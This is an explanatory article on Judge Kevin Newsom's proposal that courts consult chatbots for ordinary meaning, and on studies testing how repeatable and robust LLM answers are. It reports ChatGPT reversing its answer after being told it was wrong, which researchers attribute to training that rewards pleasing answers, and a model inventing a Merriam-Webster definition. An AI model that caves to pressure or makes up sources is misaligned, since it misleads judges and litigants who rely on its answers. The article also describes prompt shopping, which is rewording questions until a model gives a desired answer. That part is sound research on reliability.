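# Do Large Language Models Give Reliable Evidence of Ordinary Meaning? Empirical Tests of Judge Kevin Newsom's Proposal

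## Judge Newsom's proposal and the three properties it depends on

The ordinary meaning of a word or phrase in a legal text is what it would convey to an ordinary speaker of the language. American courts look for it when a statute, contract or insurance policy leaves a term undefined and the parties disagree about what the term covers. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, suggested that judges might ask chatbots like ChatGPT what such terms ordinarily mean. These chatbots are built on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Legal scholars and linguists have since tested whether the answers stay the same when someone repeats or rewords the question, and whether they match what ordinary people say.

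### Ordinary meaning as a question of fact

US courts adopted the rule from English courts, according to *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation*, and it now matters most to textualist judges, who read a law by what its words would communicate to a reasonable reader. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote in 1988 that the meaning of statutes lies in "the understanding of the objectively reasonable person" and not in the minds of the legislators (quoted in Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia, 2023, *Textualism's Defining Moment*).

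If meaning depends on what readers would understand, a claim about meaning is partly a claim about people, so evidence can count for or against it. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that the vast majority of textualist scholars and judges accept this. The question is only partly factual, because a court must still decide whose understanding counts, at what date, and what to do when speakers disagree.

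Judges mostly rely on dictionaries and on linguistic canons, which are rules of thumb for reading legal language. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, calls both ubiquitous and notes an old suspicion that judges cite them to justify a result they already prefer. A dictionary lists the senses a word can have but seldom settles a borderline case. Two newer tools, corpora and surveys, are more openly empirical. A corpus is a searchable collection of texts in which a researcher can count how writers use a word, but it may contain few passages about an unusual object. A survey puts the disputed question to a sample of people, but it takes time and money that a court rarely has.

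### The trampoline case

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit considered an insurance dispute over a ground-level trampoline. James Snell, an Alabama landscaper, had installed it in a client's backyard. He dug a pit, laid drains, built concrete-block retaining walls with a wooden cap, and lowered the assembled trampoline into the hole. A few years later a girl fell off it and, according to her father's complaint, struck her face on the wooden board. Snell's liability policy covered injuries arising from a single listed operation, "Insured performs landscaping." The insurer refused to defend him, and the trial court agreed that the everyday meaning of "landscaping" did not include installing a trampoline.

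The appeals court ruled for the insurer without deciding what "landscaping" means. Snell had answered "No" when his insurance application asked whether he built or erected recreational or playground equipment. Under Alabama law the application is part of the policy, so that answer defeated his claim even if the court read "landscaping" in his favor. Judge Newsom joined the court's opinion in full. He discussed chatbots in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result, and his remarks did not affect the outcome.

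Newsom had still spent many hours on the word "landscaping." The dictionaries gave him no single test. Requiring landscaping to be natural would exclude walkways and accent lights, and requiring it to serve beauty would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which he had once done himself and thought of as landscaping. Photographs of Snell's work did not look like landscaping to him, but he could not say why. One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" The answer described altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, with planting, paths, fences and water features among the examples. The next question was "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT answered yes, saying this "can be considered a part of landscaping."

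Judge Newsom also put both questions to Google's Bard. Its answer to the second was yes under a broad definition of landscaping and no under a narrow one limited to vegetation, but ultimately that this was a matter of opinion. He concluded that both products' answers indicated that Snell's work, including the pit and the retaining wall, "just might be landscaping." That is a generous reading of Bard's answer, and he had not mentioned the pit or the wall in the question.

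On reflection, he preferred his first question. He wrote that models are best at showing how people use a word, as a dictionary does, and less suited to applying the word to a set of facts. But the general answer does little more than the dictionaries did to settle the dispute. A trampoline alters the visible features of a yard for a practical purpose, yet it is not much like a path, a fence or a pond.

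### Thirty answers about physical restraint

The Eleventh Circuit decided the second case, *United States v. Deleon*, in September 2024. Joseph Deleon had pointed a handgun at a convenience-store cashier across a counter, taken the money and left, all in about a minute. Nothing in the record indicates that he touched the cashier. The federal Sentencing Guidelines prescribe a harsher sentencing range for a robbery if "any person was physically restrained" to help carry it out. The court's earlier decisions had applied that increase whenever a robber left the victim no choice but to comply. Judge Newsom agreed that the panel had to follow those decisions, but he thought they misread the phrase.

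Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase "physically restrained." His colleague Judge Rosenbaum had looked up the two words separately and combined their definitions, which works here but would fail for an expression like "white noise." So Newsom asked ChatGPT, and then Anthropic's Claude, what the phrase meant. When he asked Claude again, the answer was shorter and had fewer examples. This troubled him, so he ran a small experiment. On August 9, 2024, he asked the free versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" He asked each model ten times, in a new chat each time.

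The thirty answers varied in length, structure and examples, though all ten of Gemini's opened with the same sentence. Judge Newsom found a "common core" in all thirty, which was that physical restraint requires tangible force, either through bodily contact or through some device or instrument. The appendix to *Deleon*, which prints every answer, largely supports his finding, and none of the answers lists a pointed gun or a threat as a form of restraint.

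Some of the variation is less marginal than Judge Newsom suggested. Four of Claude's ten answers list blocking a person's path as an example of physical restraint, which could matter in a robbery where the gunman stands in the doorway. Judge Newsom also judged how similar the answers were by reading them, without a scoring rule. He tested only how consistently the phrase was defined. He did not ask whether a cashier held at gunpoint is physically restrained, so his experiment does not show whether answers to that question would be consistent.

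### What he claims for the method

Judge Newsom's main argument in *Snell* is that ordinary meaning rests on how people talk, and models learn from an enormous quantity of what people write, from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. He drew on Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams's work on asking GPT about statutory terms, including their figure of 400 to 500 billion words for GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data. He conceded that the data omit speech that never reaches the internet, which may leave out poorer and rural communities in particular. He also reported that ChatGPT, when asked for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan," described only the sled, though in parts of the American South and Midland the word can also mean a knitted cap.

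Newsom also argued that models predict which words people will use in which context, and so can distinguish the bat in an attic from the bat in a baseball player's hands. In *Deleon* he extended this argument to phrases that dictionaries omit.

Judge Newsom also claims that the method is cheap and transparent. His own queries cost nothing, and a judge can publish the exact question and answer, while judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another. He ranked chatbots above surveys, which he called "wildly impractical" for courts, and above corpora, whose compilers must choose what to include. In *Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert reply that these advantages are insufficient and that corpora are still the better tool. In their favor, a researcher can read the passages behind a corpus count, whereas Judge Newsom acknowledged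 that it is next to impossible to tell which training texts lie behind a chatbot's answer.

Newsom foresaw that lawyers and judges might switch models or reword their questions (prompt shopping) until they got the answer they wanted. He thought the danger was smaller than with dictionaries and canons, provided that users fully disclose their research, and he advised them to try several prompts and models and report the range of results. Disclosure works only if it includes the queries that produced unwanted answers. The protection these measures give also depends on how much the answers change with the wording, which he did not measure.

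Finally, Newsom proposed using chatbots' answers as additional data points alongside dictionaries, canons and context. He rejected the idea that a judge should mechanically apply a model's definition.

Judge Newsom has not retreated from his proposal. The Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts in a Large Language Model World* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 *Yale Law Journal* article in which he and his chief law clerk, Alana Frederick, distinguish a text's abstract "meaning" from the "understanding" that readers reach in context, and argue that LLMs may offer insight into that understanding. Other judges are divided. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), a dissenting judge on the District of Columbia's highest court cited ChatGPT's answers on the danger of leaving a dog in a hot car, and a colleague urged caution. In *Chaudhry v. Thorsen* (March 2026), a federal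 court in Illinois refused to accept chatbot output offering innocent senses of "groomer" and added that this was not the use Judge Newsom had envisioned.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model builds its answer piece by piece rather than looking a word up. Given a prompt, which is the input text, including the question, it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The software picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

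The software usually picks each word partly by chance. Suppose a model assigns "yes" a probability of 60 percent and "no" 40 percent after the trampoline question. If the software samples in proportion, four runs in ten will begin with "no," and each run will give reasons that fit its first word. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1 the split stays at 60 to 40. At 0.5 it becomes about 69 to 31, and at 2 about 55 to 45. At zero the software always takes the likelier word, so "yes" comes out essentially every time, and a reader who sees only the answers cannot tell whether its probability was 60 percent or 99 percent.

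Judge Newsom had no control over this setting in the free chatbots, though a clerk obtained one answer at temperature zero through a paid OpenAI tool, and it matched the others in substance. He came to see the variation between answers as an advantage. He reasoned that if one asked millions of Americans what "physically restrained" means, their answers would also vary in their details but have a common core. This comparison is weaker than it looks because ten runs sample one model ten times rather than many people. How much the model's answers vary also depends partly on a setting that the company chose, so they may vary more or less than speakers' answers would.

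A model trained only to predict text is a base model. Chatbots run on instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and answer questions, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. This further training shifts the model's probabilities, so they no longer simply reflect how often writers used a word in a certain way. Waldon and colleagues call it a myth that chatbots are optimized to make correct statements about ordinary language. A direct query, which asks the chatbot what a term means or covers, calls for a statement about usage, and the model may well produce one by drawing on dictionaries and other people's definitions, without anything like a tally of how people use the word.

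### Repeatability, robustness and agreement

Whether such answers can serve as evidence depends on three separate properties. Repeatability is whether a model gives the same answer when someone runs the same prompt again. Judge Newsom first repeated his question to Claude within a single chat, but earlier turns in a conversation are part of the prompt, so he opened a new chat for each run of his experiment. Robustness to wording is whether the answer stays the same when someone rephrases the question without changing what it asks. Agreement with speakers is how closely a model's answers match those of a sample of ordinary people asked the same question.

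A model can have any of these properties without the others. For example, a program that answers "covered" to every insurance question is perfectly repeatable and robust, but useless. If most speakers would say "covered" in half of the disputes, the program matches the majority half the time, which is as often as a coin flip would on average.

If 70 of 100 people say "covered" in a dispute, a model that returns "covered" in 70 of 100 runs reproduces the division among speakers exactly, but two runs picked at random will contradict each other 42 percent of the time. If the proportion stays at 70 percent however the question is phrased, the model is also robust in its overall tendency, though still not repeatable. A third model, at temperature zero, might always answer "yes" to "Is this landscaping?" and "no" to "Does landscaping include this?", which would make it repeatable but not robust.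 A researcher who used only one of those wordings to compare it with speakers could find excellent agreement or none, depending on the wording.

*Deleon* offers evidence only on the first property. Judge Newsom recommended varying the prompt but reported no such test, and Waldon and colleagues have since found that very subtle changes to a prompt can produce opposite answers. James Grimmelmann and colleagues object on grounds of both consistency and validity in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), according to a summary in the Colorado Lawyer. On agreement with speakers, Judge Newsom compared the models' answers with his own sense of English and with Judge Rosenbaum's dictionary reading, neither of which is a sample of the public. Measuring agreement requires the kind of survey he thought impractical for courts, but researchers don't need to run a new one for every case. They can ask a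 model questions that people have already answered and compare the responses.

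## Repeating and slightly changing Judge Newsom's own questions

In *Snell*, Judge Newsom reported a single answer from ChatGPT to the trampoline question. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, who prefer corpora to chatbots, put the same question to ChatGPT 100 times and reported the results in The Volokh Conspiracy's *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?*. Sixty-eight answers were versions of yes. Another 18 were that installing the trampoline could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and 14 were that it could be under certain conditions. Their draft article dates from 2024, so the model they tested is at least two years old.

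The extent of the conflict among these answers depends on how the 18 in the middle are read. In the blog post, Lee and Egbert treat them as essentially "no," so nearly one answer in five contradicts the majority. In the article, as Waldon and colleagues quote it, the label for the same group begins "Could be." Under that label, none of the 100 answers is a flat no, and ChatGPT wavered mostly over how well the word fits. In a real dispute, both sides could probably quote an answer like these 18 in their briefs.

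If each run has an independent 68 percent chance of producing a yes, three runs will all say yes about 31 percent of the time (0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68), and ten runs only about 2 percent of the time. So a judge who asks three times may well see no variation, while one who asks ten times, as Newsom did in *Deleon*, will almost certainly see some. Repetition also helps a lawyer who wants a particular answer. At these rates, the lawyer has an 86 percent chance of getting "not the traditional sense" at least once in ten tries, without changing a word of the question.

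Lee and Egbert also tried contradicting ChatGPT. After it answered yes, they told it that this was incorrect and asked the original question again. It then answered that landscaping "typically does not include" such an installation. This single conversation doesn't measure repeatability, because the objection had become part of the prompt. Waldon and colleagues attribute such reversals to training that rewards pleasing answers, and they point out that no judge would publish an exchange that showed such obvious pressure. A less scrupulous user could publish only the last answer. Earlier conversations can also influence an answer by accident. In 2025 ChatGPT carried information from earlier chats into later ones, even a newly opened one, unless the user chose a temporary chat.

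### Variation at temperature zero

Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, which should in principle remove it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured this variation on 500 US federal appeals court cases that had divided the judges. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and change the names so that the tested models would not recognize the case. They then asked three models which party should win, repeating each question 20 times with identical text and the temperature at zero.

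They called a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers named a different party from the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4 percent. They also tested o1 itself, a reasoning model, which is trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Although OpenAI fixes o1's temperature at 1, the model was unstable on only 14 of the 50 questions they gave it.

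The companies disclose too little for outsiders to be sure of the cause. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations, and that identical requests may go to different machines. Such tiny differences change the model's choice of word only when two words are almost tied. But the models wrote out a long analysis before naming a winner, and one different word early on can lead to a different argument. A legal expert who compared pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in the weight given to the same considerations.

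Definitions can vary in the same way. For the 2025 student note *Extraordinary Meaning*, Miller asked an OpenAI model twice at temperature zero for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping." The two answers began identically, but one went on to list building terraces and creating water features, while the other listed constructing water features and "arranging outdoor furniture." A trampoline is arguably more like outdoor furniture than like a terrace, so even this small difference could help one side.

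The percentages from the appeals cases do not apply to questions of ordinary meaning, because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked who should win and chose cases on which judges had disagreed. Their criterion for stability is also strict. A model that named the same party 95 percent of the time would still count as unstable on about 64 percent of such questions, and GPT-4o and Gemini gave nearly unanimous answers to many of the questions on which they were counted as unstable. But for questions of ordinary meaning too, setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee the same answer twice, at least for these models from 2024.

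### Reporting the spread of many runs

One response is that a court should look at all the answers together. Engel and McAdams, in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, argue that a distribution of answers is more useful evidence than the single "best" answer, and they ran each of their prompts 100 times on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Miller also recommends prompting in large batches, and advises judges to register a research plan before they start, use only one model at a low temperature, and export the results so that others can check them. But Miller thinks practical problems, such as invented facts and private control of the models, currently rule out regular use by courts.

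Reporting how often the model gave each answer would have improved on the single answer in *Snell*. "Yes in 68 of 100 runs" is more informative than "yes," and more repeatable, since another 100 runs of the same model at the same settings would usually give between 55 and 81 yeses. A survey also gets different answers to the same question, and the proportions are its finding. Lee and Egbert therefore conclude too quickly that when the same question gets different answers, those answers must be matters of opinion and not empirical facts.

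It is less clear what the chatbot's proportions measure. They depend on the temperature, and Miller's recommendations of a low temperature and a large batch of runs conflict. A low temperature suppresses the variation that a large batch would reveal, so a model that gives yes only a slightly higher probability than no may output yes in nearly all of 100 runs. The spread of answers isn't a dependable sign of ambiguity in the text either. All three models were unstable on only 24 of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's 500 questions. That is about twice the number expected if the models' unstable questions were unrelated, but most of the instability was still specific to one model or another. Only a comparison with speakers can show whether the proportions resemble those among speakers.

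### Two altered questions

Asking the same question many times also doesn't test whether its wording affects the answers. Waldon and colleagues set out to show that a user could get opposite answers with wording that looks neutral. They chose Ministral-8B-Instruct-2410, a small instruction-tuned model from the French company Mistral AI, which anyone can download and run. They set the temperature to 0.1 and fixed the seed, the number the software uses to generate its random choices, so that others could reproduce the answers exactly.

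Ministral's answers to Judge Newsom's original questions resembled those he had received. It said that installing an in-ground trampoline "can be considered a form of landscaping," though "hardscaping" would be more accurate. It described hardscaping as the part of landscaping that uses nonliving materials such as stone and concrete. It defined "physically restrained" as being held back or prevented from moving "by physical force or means."

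The researchers then edited the questions by hand until the answers changed. To the trampoline question they added, "If not, what would you call it?" Ministral now answered that the work is "not typically considered 'landscaping' in the traditional sense" and suggested other names, including "recreational structure installation." For the other phrase, they asked what "kinds of meanings" ordinary English associates with it. Ministral listed six. The first two involved a person or device holding someone back, with handcuffs and a straitjacket among the examples. The next three were about preventing harm, legal and medical settings, and sports, and the sixth was feeling held back emotionally or psychologically. The answer ended by describing the key idea as a limit on the person's physical freedom.

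Waldon and colleagues consider the added trampoline question neutral, and they read both new answers as contradicting the old ones. The trampoline answers do contradict each other, because both count hardscaping as part of landscaping but only the first counts the trampoline as hardscaping. It is less clear that the added words are neutral. They call for a name only if the answer is no, so a yes leaves half of the prompt unanswered, and training that rewards complete and helpful answers may favor a no. A human listener might also take the words as a hint that the questioner has doubts. Waldon and colleagues did not test the two versions on people, so nobody knows whether Ministral shifted more than people would. Still, a judge could easily add those words in good faith, which is enough to support the paper's practical warning.

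The low temperature makes it harder to tell how much the added words changed the model's probabilities. Both answers begin "Installing an in-ground trampoline," but one continues with "can be" and the other with "is not." Suppose the added words lowered the probability of "can be" from 55 to 45 percent. At a temperature of 1, few users would notice. At 0.1, the software would choose "can be" 88 percent of the time before the change and 12 percent after it. A modest change in the probabilities can therefore reverse the printed answer, and one answer per wording is not enough to distinguish a modest change from a large one.

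The result for "physically restrained" is weaker. The second answer still opens by defining the phrase as being held back or prevented from moving "by physical means," and it introduces the emotional sense as a broader use. Judge Newsom also asked for the ordinary meaning, while the new question was for a list of meanings, which implies that there are several. A dictionary might also give a core sense followed by an extended one, and few readers would call that a contradiction. But the last sentence of the answer drops the requirement of physical means, and a prosecutor in *Deleon* could have quoted that sentence alone.

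The authors call the exercise a proof of concept. They tested one small model on two phrases, report a single answer to each question, and acknowledge that larger models may be harder to manipulate. Because they looked for wordings that would change the answer, the exercise shows that such wordings exist but not how common they are. Jonathan Choi and, separately, Purushothama and colleagues have tested that on a larger scale.

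Even so, the exercise weakens Judge Newsom's view that disclosure makes manipulation a small risk. Lawyers have long accused judges of "dictionary shopping," or picking the dictionary that supports the result they want. Waldon and colleagues see prompt shopping as a new form of the same danger. A judge may do it unintentionally, by rewording a question until the expected answer appears and then stopping. They add that software that refines prompts automatically could find neutral-looking wordings with little human effort. Fixing the seed, which they recommend, lets others reproduce an answer but doesn't prevent prompt shopping, because a user can try many seeds as easily as many wordings and report only one.

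### Talk about words and the use of words

Waldon and colleagues explain why a few extra words matter so much, even if the model has learned how people use "landscaping", by distinguishing the use of a word from talk about it. A homeowner who writes that the landscaping took two weeks is using the word, while a dictionary entry, a grammar lesson or a forum post about what "landscaping" covers is talk about it. The training data contain plenty of both, so the answer to a direct query may simply repeat what people say about the word.

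Some of this talk is wrong. The authors quote a post from an English learners' forum with the false rule that a singular noun should always follow "any"; "I have not eaten any blueberries" is a counterexample. They found similar errors in public datasets that developers use for further training. In one, a model's answer listed "ring," "wing," "king" and "stung" as rhymes for "flung," and human raters gave it 3 out of 4 for helpfulness and 2 out of 4 for correctness. The authors give a few striking examples but did not measure how much such material affects a model's answers.

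*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) provides better evidence that the two can differ. It compares two ways of finding out what a model has learned about English. One is to ask the model, for example, whether "Every child have studied" is a good sentence of English. The other is to check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "Every child has studied" or to "Every child have studied", without asking it any question about language.

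They ran both methods on three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The tasks included predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible ending (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview) and telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The two methods often gave different results, and reading the probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking. Asking worked better when the prompt included both sentences than when it included only one. The stated judgments matched the probabilities less closely as the task and its wording moved further from predicting the next word.

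Waldon and colleagues apply this to *Snell* with a hypothetical example. A model might assign a very low probability to the phrase "landscaping work such as installing recreational equipment," compared with phrases naming other activities that people mention about as often, and still answer yes when asked whether installing such equipment is landscaping. The article did not measure these probabilities. Even if it had, a low probability could mean only that people seldom write about the activity in connection with landscaping. Corpora have the same problem with unusual objects.

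Hu and Levy's models are also very old. The largest Flan-T5 they used had three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Hu and Levy could not include ChatGPT or GPT-4 because OpenAI did not release token probabilities for its chat models. Their tasks had correct answers, but the question of whether a borderline case counts as landscaping may not have one.

Hu and Levy's main warning is that a bad answer to a question about language does not prove that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, because the model may have learned a pattern that its answer doesn't reflect. Critics can therefore cite wavering answers about trampolines as evidence against using direct questions to find out what a model has learned about usage, but those answers don't show whether another method, such as measuring token probabilities, would do better.

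### Disclosure, and a different use for chatbots

Waldon and colleagues offer a checklist for anyone who uses a model in legal interpretation. They advise using open models, because a company can change or withdraw a closed one, and the opposing party then can't put its own questions to the same system. They recommend recording the exact model and version, the date for a closed model, every prompt and answer, the temperature and other settings, the maximum length of an answer, and how much earlier conversation the model took into account. Like Judge Newsom, they recommend trying several models and wordings and reporting all the results. They also advise checking any factual claims independently and, where possible, consulting linguists and AI specialists.

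Most of these steps make a result easier to check, but they can't show that the user has reported every attempt. Miller's proposal to register the plan in advance partly solves this problem. If a judge or an expert witness commits to the models, wordings and number of runs before asking anything, readers can at least recognize later rewordings as departures from the plan.

Even with these precautions, Waldon and colleagues would not treat the answers as evidence of ordinary meaning. They would use a chatbot to find arguments that a judge might have overlooked, much as a judge tests ideas on a law clerk. To demonstrate, they asked Ministral for the strongest argument that "physically restrained" requires tangible force and then, in a new chat, for the strongest argument that it does not. The first answer included a sensible example, police physically restraining a protester, but also an invented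 definition attributed to Merriam-Webster. The second gave the examples of a child told to stay in a bedroom and a person whom social norms keep from leaving a crowded room. Waldon and colleagues doubted that ordinary speakers would call either of them physically restrained.

Waldon and colleagues nevertheless saw an ambiguity behind the two answers. "Restrained" can describe a person held back by someone else or a person who shows restraint. A senator is verbally restrained in the first sense when a colleague talks him out of a fight, and a baseball pitcher who says little to reporters is verbally restrained in the second. Similarly, "physically restrained" could mean held back by physical means or holding back one's own movements, as a cashier does at gunpoint. The context of the Sentencing Guidelines favors the first reading. The neighboring provision covers abducted victims, and the Guidelines'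 own definition gives being "tied, bound, or locked up" as examples. Waldon and colleagues reach the same conclusion as Judge Newsom, but they base it on this context rather than on a chatbot's definition.

Variation between answers does little harm in this use, since a second answer that differs from the first may contain a new idea. The demonstration gives less reason to think the chatbot was necessary. Ministral supplied some doubtful examples, but linguists had to identify the grammatical distinction behind them and test it against real sentences. A judge working alone might have stopped at the invented dictionary entry.

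## Rewording the question systematically

The two altered questions don't show how often rewording a question without changing its meaning changes an LLM's answer. To find out, a researcher has to choose the wordings in advance and count the answers that change. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, law professors who favor using LLMs to read contracts, made an early attempt in 2023. Later tests with many more wordings and disputes have been much less favorable to using LLMs for interpretation.

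### Twenty wordings of one contract question

In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) argue that courts can use language models to estimate what the parties to a contract meant. They revisited well-known contract disputes, obtained several of the original contracts, and put the disputed questions to models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2. They call the method cheap and good enough for many cases, though they stress that a sensible answer is not necessarily correct.

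Some of Arbel and Hoffman's demonstrations use only one wording of the question. In a Florida divorce, a prenuptial agreement based the wife's payment on how long the couple had been married when either party filed "a Petition for Dissolution of Marriage." She had filed after seven years, dropped the case, and filed again after ten. The choice between the two filings made a difference of $1.5 million. Arbel and Hoffman asked GPT-4 whether "the first filing or the second one" fixed the date, and it favored the second, contrary to the Florida court. A single question can't establish whether GPT-4 would have answered the same way had the second filing come first in the sentence.

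Arbel and Hoffman's treatment of a $56 million loan shows how much can depend on the exact question. The borrowers wanted to repay early, but the contract said they "shall not have the right" to do so. Under California law, a court must consider outside evidence of what the parties intended if the contract's language is "reasonably susceptible" to the borrowers' reading. Arbel and Hoffman put the same question to three models many times and got an average score of about 41 out of 100, which they read as favoring the lender. But they describe the question in one place as how likely the parties were to have intended to permit early repayment, and in another as whether the language is reasonably susceptible to that reading. A score of 41 favors the lender on the first question but arguably favors the borrowers on the second, because a reading with a 41 percent chance of being right is hard to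 call unreasonable.

Arbel and Hoffman tried to control for models' sensitivity to wording when they tested the contract dispute in *Ellington v. EMI Music*. Duke Ellington's 1961 royalty agreement bound his record company and its "other affiliate[s]," which New York's highest court held meant only the affiliates that existed when the parties signed. Arbel and Hoffman had GPT-4 write 20 versions of the question, then asked three models each version ten times at a temperature of 1, which gave 200 answers per model. The most common answer was that later affiliates counted too, although Llama-2's answers gave some support to the court's reading. They concluded that models could be a useful check on judges' overconfidence, and that asking many versions of a question might reduce the influence of any one framing.

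The design mixes variation between wordings with variation between repeated answers to the same wording. Suppose 60 of a model's 200 answers favor the court. Each of the 20 wordings might produce three such answers in ten, in which case the wording makes no difference. Or six wordings might always produce them and the other fourteen never, in which case a lawyer who knows the six can get whichever answer the client needs. Arbel and Hoffman discuss each model's overall leaning, which would be the same in both cases.

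### Two thousand paraphrases of each dispute

Jonathan Choi, also a law professor, tested the approach on a much larger scale in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that he took five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. For every paraphrase, he measured the relative probability of the two possible answers. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 30 percent and "no" 10 percent, with the rest spread over other words, the relative probability of "yes" is 75 percent. Because this measure uses the probabilities directly, random sampling doesn't affect it, and any variation between paraphrases comes from the wording.

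Choi found that answers depended considerably on how the question was worded, across several models, training methods and ways of turning a model's output into an answer. Hu and Levy's work suggested that probabilities often reveal more of what a model has learned than its stated judgments do, but in Choi's tests, changing how he read the answer from the output did not remove this sensitivity to wording.

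Testing more paraphrases also reveals rare reversals. If one wording in 20 reverses a model's answer, a random set of 20 wordings will contain no reversal about 36 percent of the time, and the researcher may conclude that the model is robust. A set of 2,000 will contain about 100 reversals, and a lawyer who wants the opposite answer needs only one of those wordings.

Purushothama and colleagues agree with Choi's conclusion but object to this design. Claude paraphrased the whole scenario, including the question and the disputed term, and some versions changed the wording substantially, which in a contract case can change the question. For example, if a paraphrase of the *Ellington* dispute replaced "affiliates" with "subsidiaries," a careful reader might well answer differently, and a good model should too. Some of the variation Choi measured may therefore be a proper response to a different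 text, but people would have to check the paraphrases to determine how much.

### Nine forms of the same question

Purushothama and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the final question and keeping the facts and the disputed term the same. Two of them, Brandon Waldon and Nathan Schneider, had also worked on the two-phrase test of Judge Newsom's questions. The team used 138 short scenarios, based on 46 provisions and situations from real insurance policies, that Waldon and others had written for an earlier study with human participants. In one scenario, a policy covers damage to a car and its "accessories," and the policyholder claims for a GPS device that broke in a minor accident.

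The researchers tested 15 models, of which seven were base models and eight had further training. The models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4. The rest had up to 70 billion parameters and came from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Gemma families, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "yes" and "no" (or to the labels A and B) as the first word of its answer, and counted the more likely one as the model's judgment.

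To illustrate the nine forms, the paper uses a scenario modeled on *Snell*. John is a contractor whose insurance covers claims arising from his "landscaping" work, and a family sues him over injuries on an in-ground trampoline he installed. Each question begins with an instruction to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "landscaping." The table shortens the questions, and its last column gives the share of all 2,070 combinations of a model and a scenario in which that form's answer differed from the answer most of the nine forms produced.

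| Form of the question | Answer that means "covered" | Differed from the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Yes | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Yes | 13% |
| Is John not covered, yes or no? | No | 24% |
| Is John covered? A. Not covered. B. Covered. | B | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | Yes | 24% |
| Is John covered? A. Covered. B. Not covered. | A | 39% |
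| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Yes | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | No | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | No | 61% |

All nine forms produced the same judgment in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations. Coin tosses would produce about eight unanimous results, since nine coins all land the same way up once in 256 tries on average. Five of the nine unanimous results came from GPT-4, three from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-8B, and one from Ministral-8B, the model in the two-phrase test.

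GPT-4 looks far more consistent on a less demanding measure than unanimity. All nine forms agreed on just 5 of the 138 scenarios, but at least seven agreed on 125, compared with about 25 expected from coin flips. In 63 scenarios, exactly one form disagreed with the other eight. Someone who picked one of the nine forms at random would get the majority answer about 82 percent of the time. For all 15 models together, the figure is 68 percent. The minimum possible is 56 percent, because at least five of nine two-way answers must agree.

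Some of the failures are crude. The base version of Llama-70B mostly picked whichever option came first. It judged 83 percent of the claims covered when "covered" was the first option, but only 4 percent when the researchers swapped the two options. Instruction tuning nearly removed this fault. The tuned version judged 32 percent covered with one order and 34 percent with the other. But it judged 43 percent of claims covered when the question was "Is John covered?" and 87 percent when it was "Is John not covered?" It must therefore have contradicted itself in at least 44 percent of the scenarios by answering "no" to both questions.

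Instruction tuning also changed the answers in ways that nobody could have predicted from the base model. On the plain yes-or-no form, the base version of Llama-8B judged 80 of the 138 claims covered, and its tuned version judged none covered. For Google's Gemma, the number rose from 39 to 131 after tuning. Judge Newsom's argument relies on the large body of text that models learn from, which was the same for both versions in each pair, but the further training changed the answers on most of the claims.

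### Whether the standard is too strict

Nine-way agreement is a demanding test, and no judge would ask some of the questions. "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" makes the reader untangle two negatives, and Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that people find such questions hard too. For five of the 15 models, this form moved the probabilities furthest from those for the plain yes-or-no form. GPT-4's shift was 0.56 on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (completely different ones), so many of its near-misses may come from this question.

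The study also has no human results to compare with the models' inconsistency. People in the earlier study saw none of the nine forms. For each scenario, they were simply asked whether the claim was covered under the policy, and could answer yes, no or "can't decide." People would probably also be inconsistent across the nine forms, since survey researchers have long known that respondents are influenced by the order of the options and tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. A fair test of robustness would give people the same rewordings and measure whether the models change their answers more often than people do.

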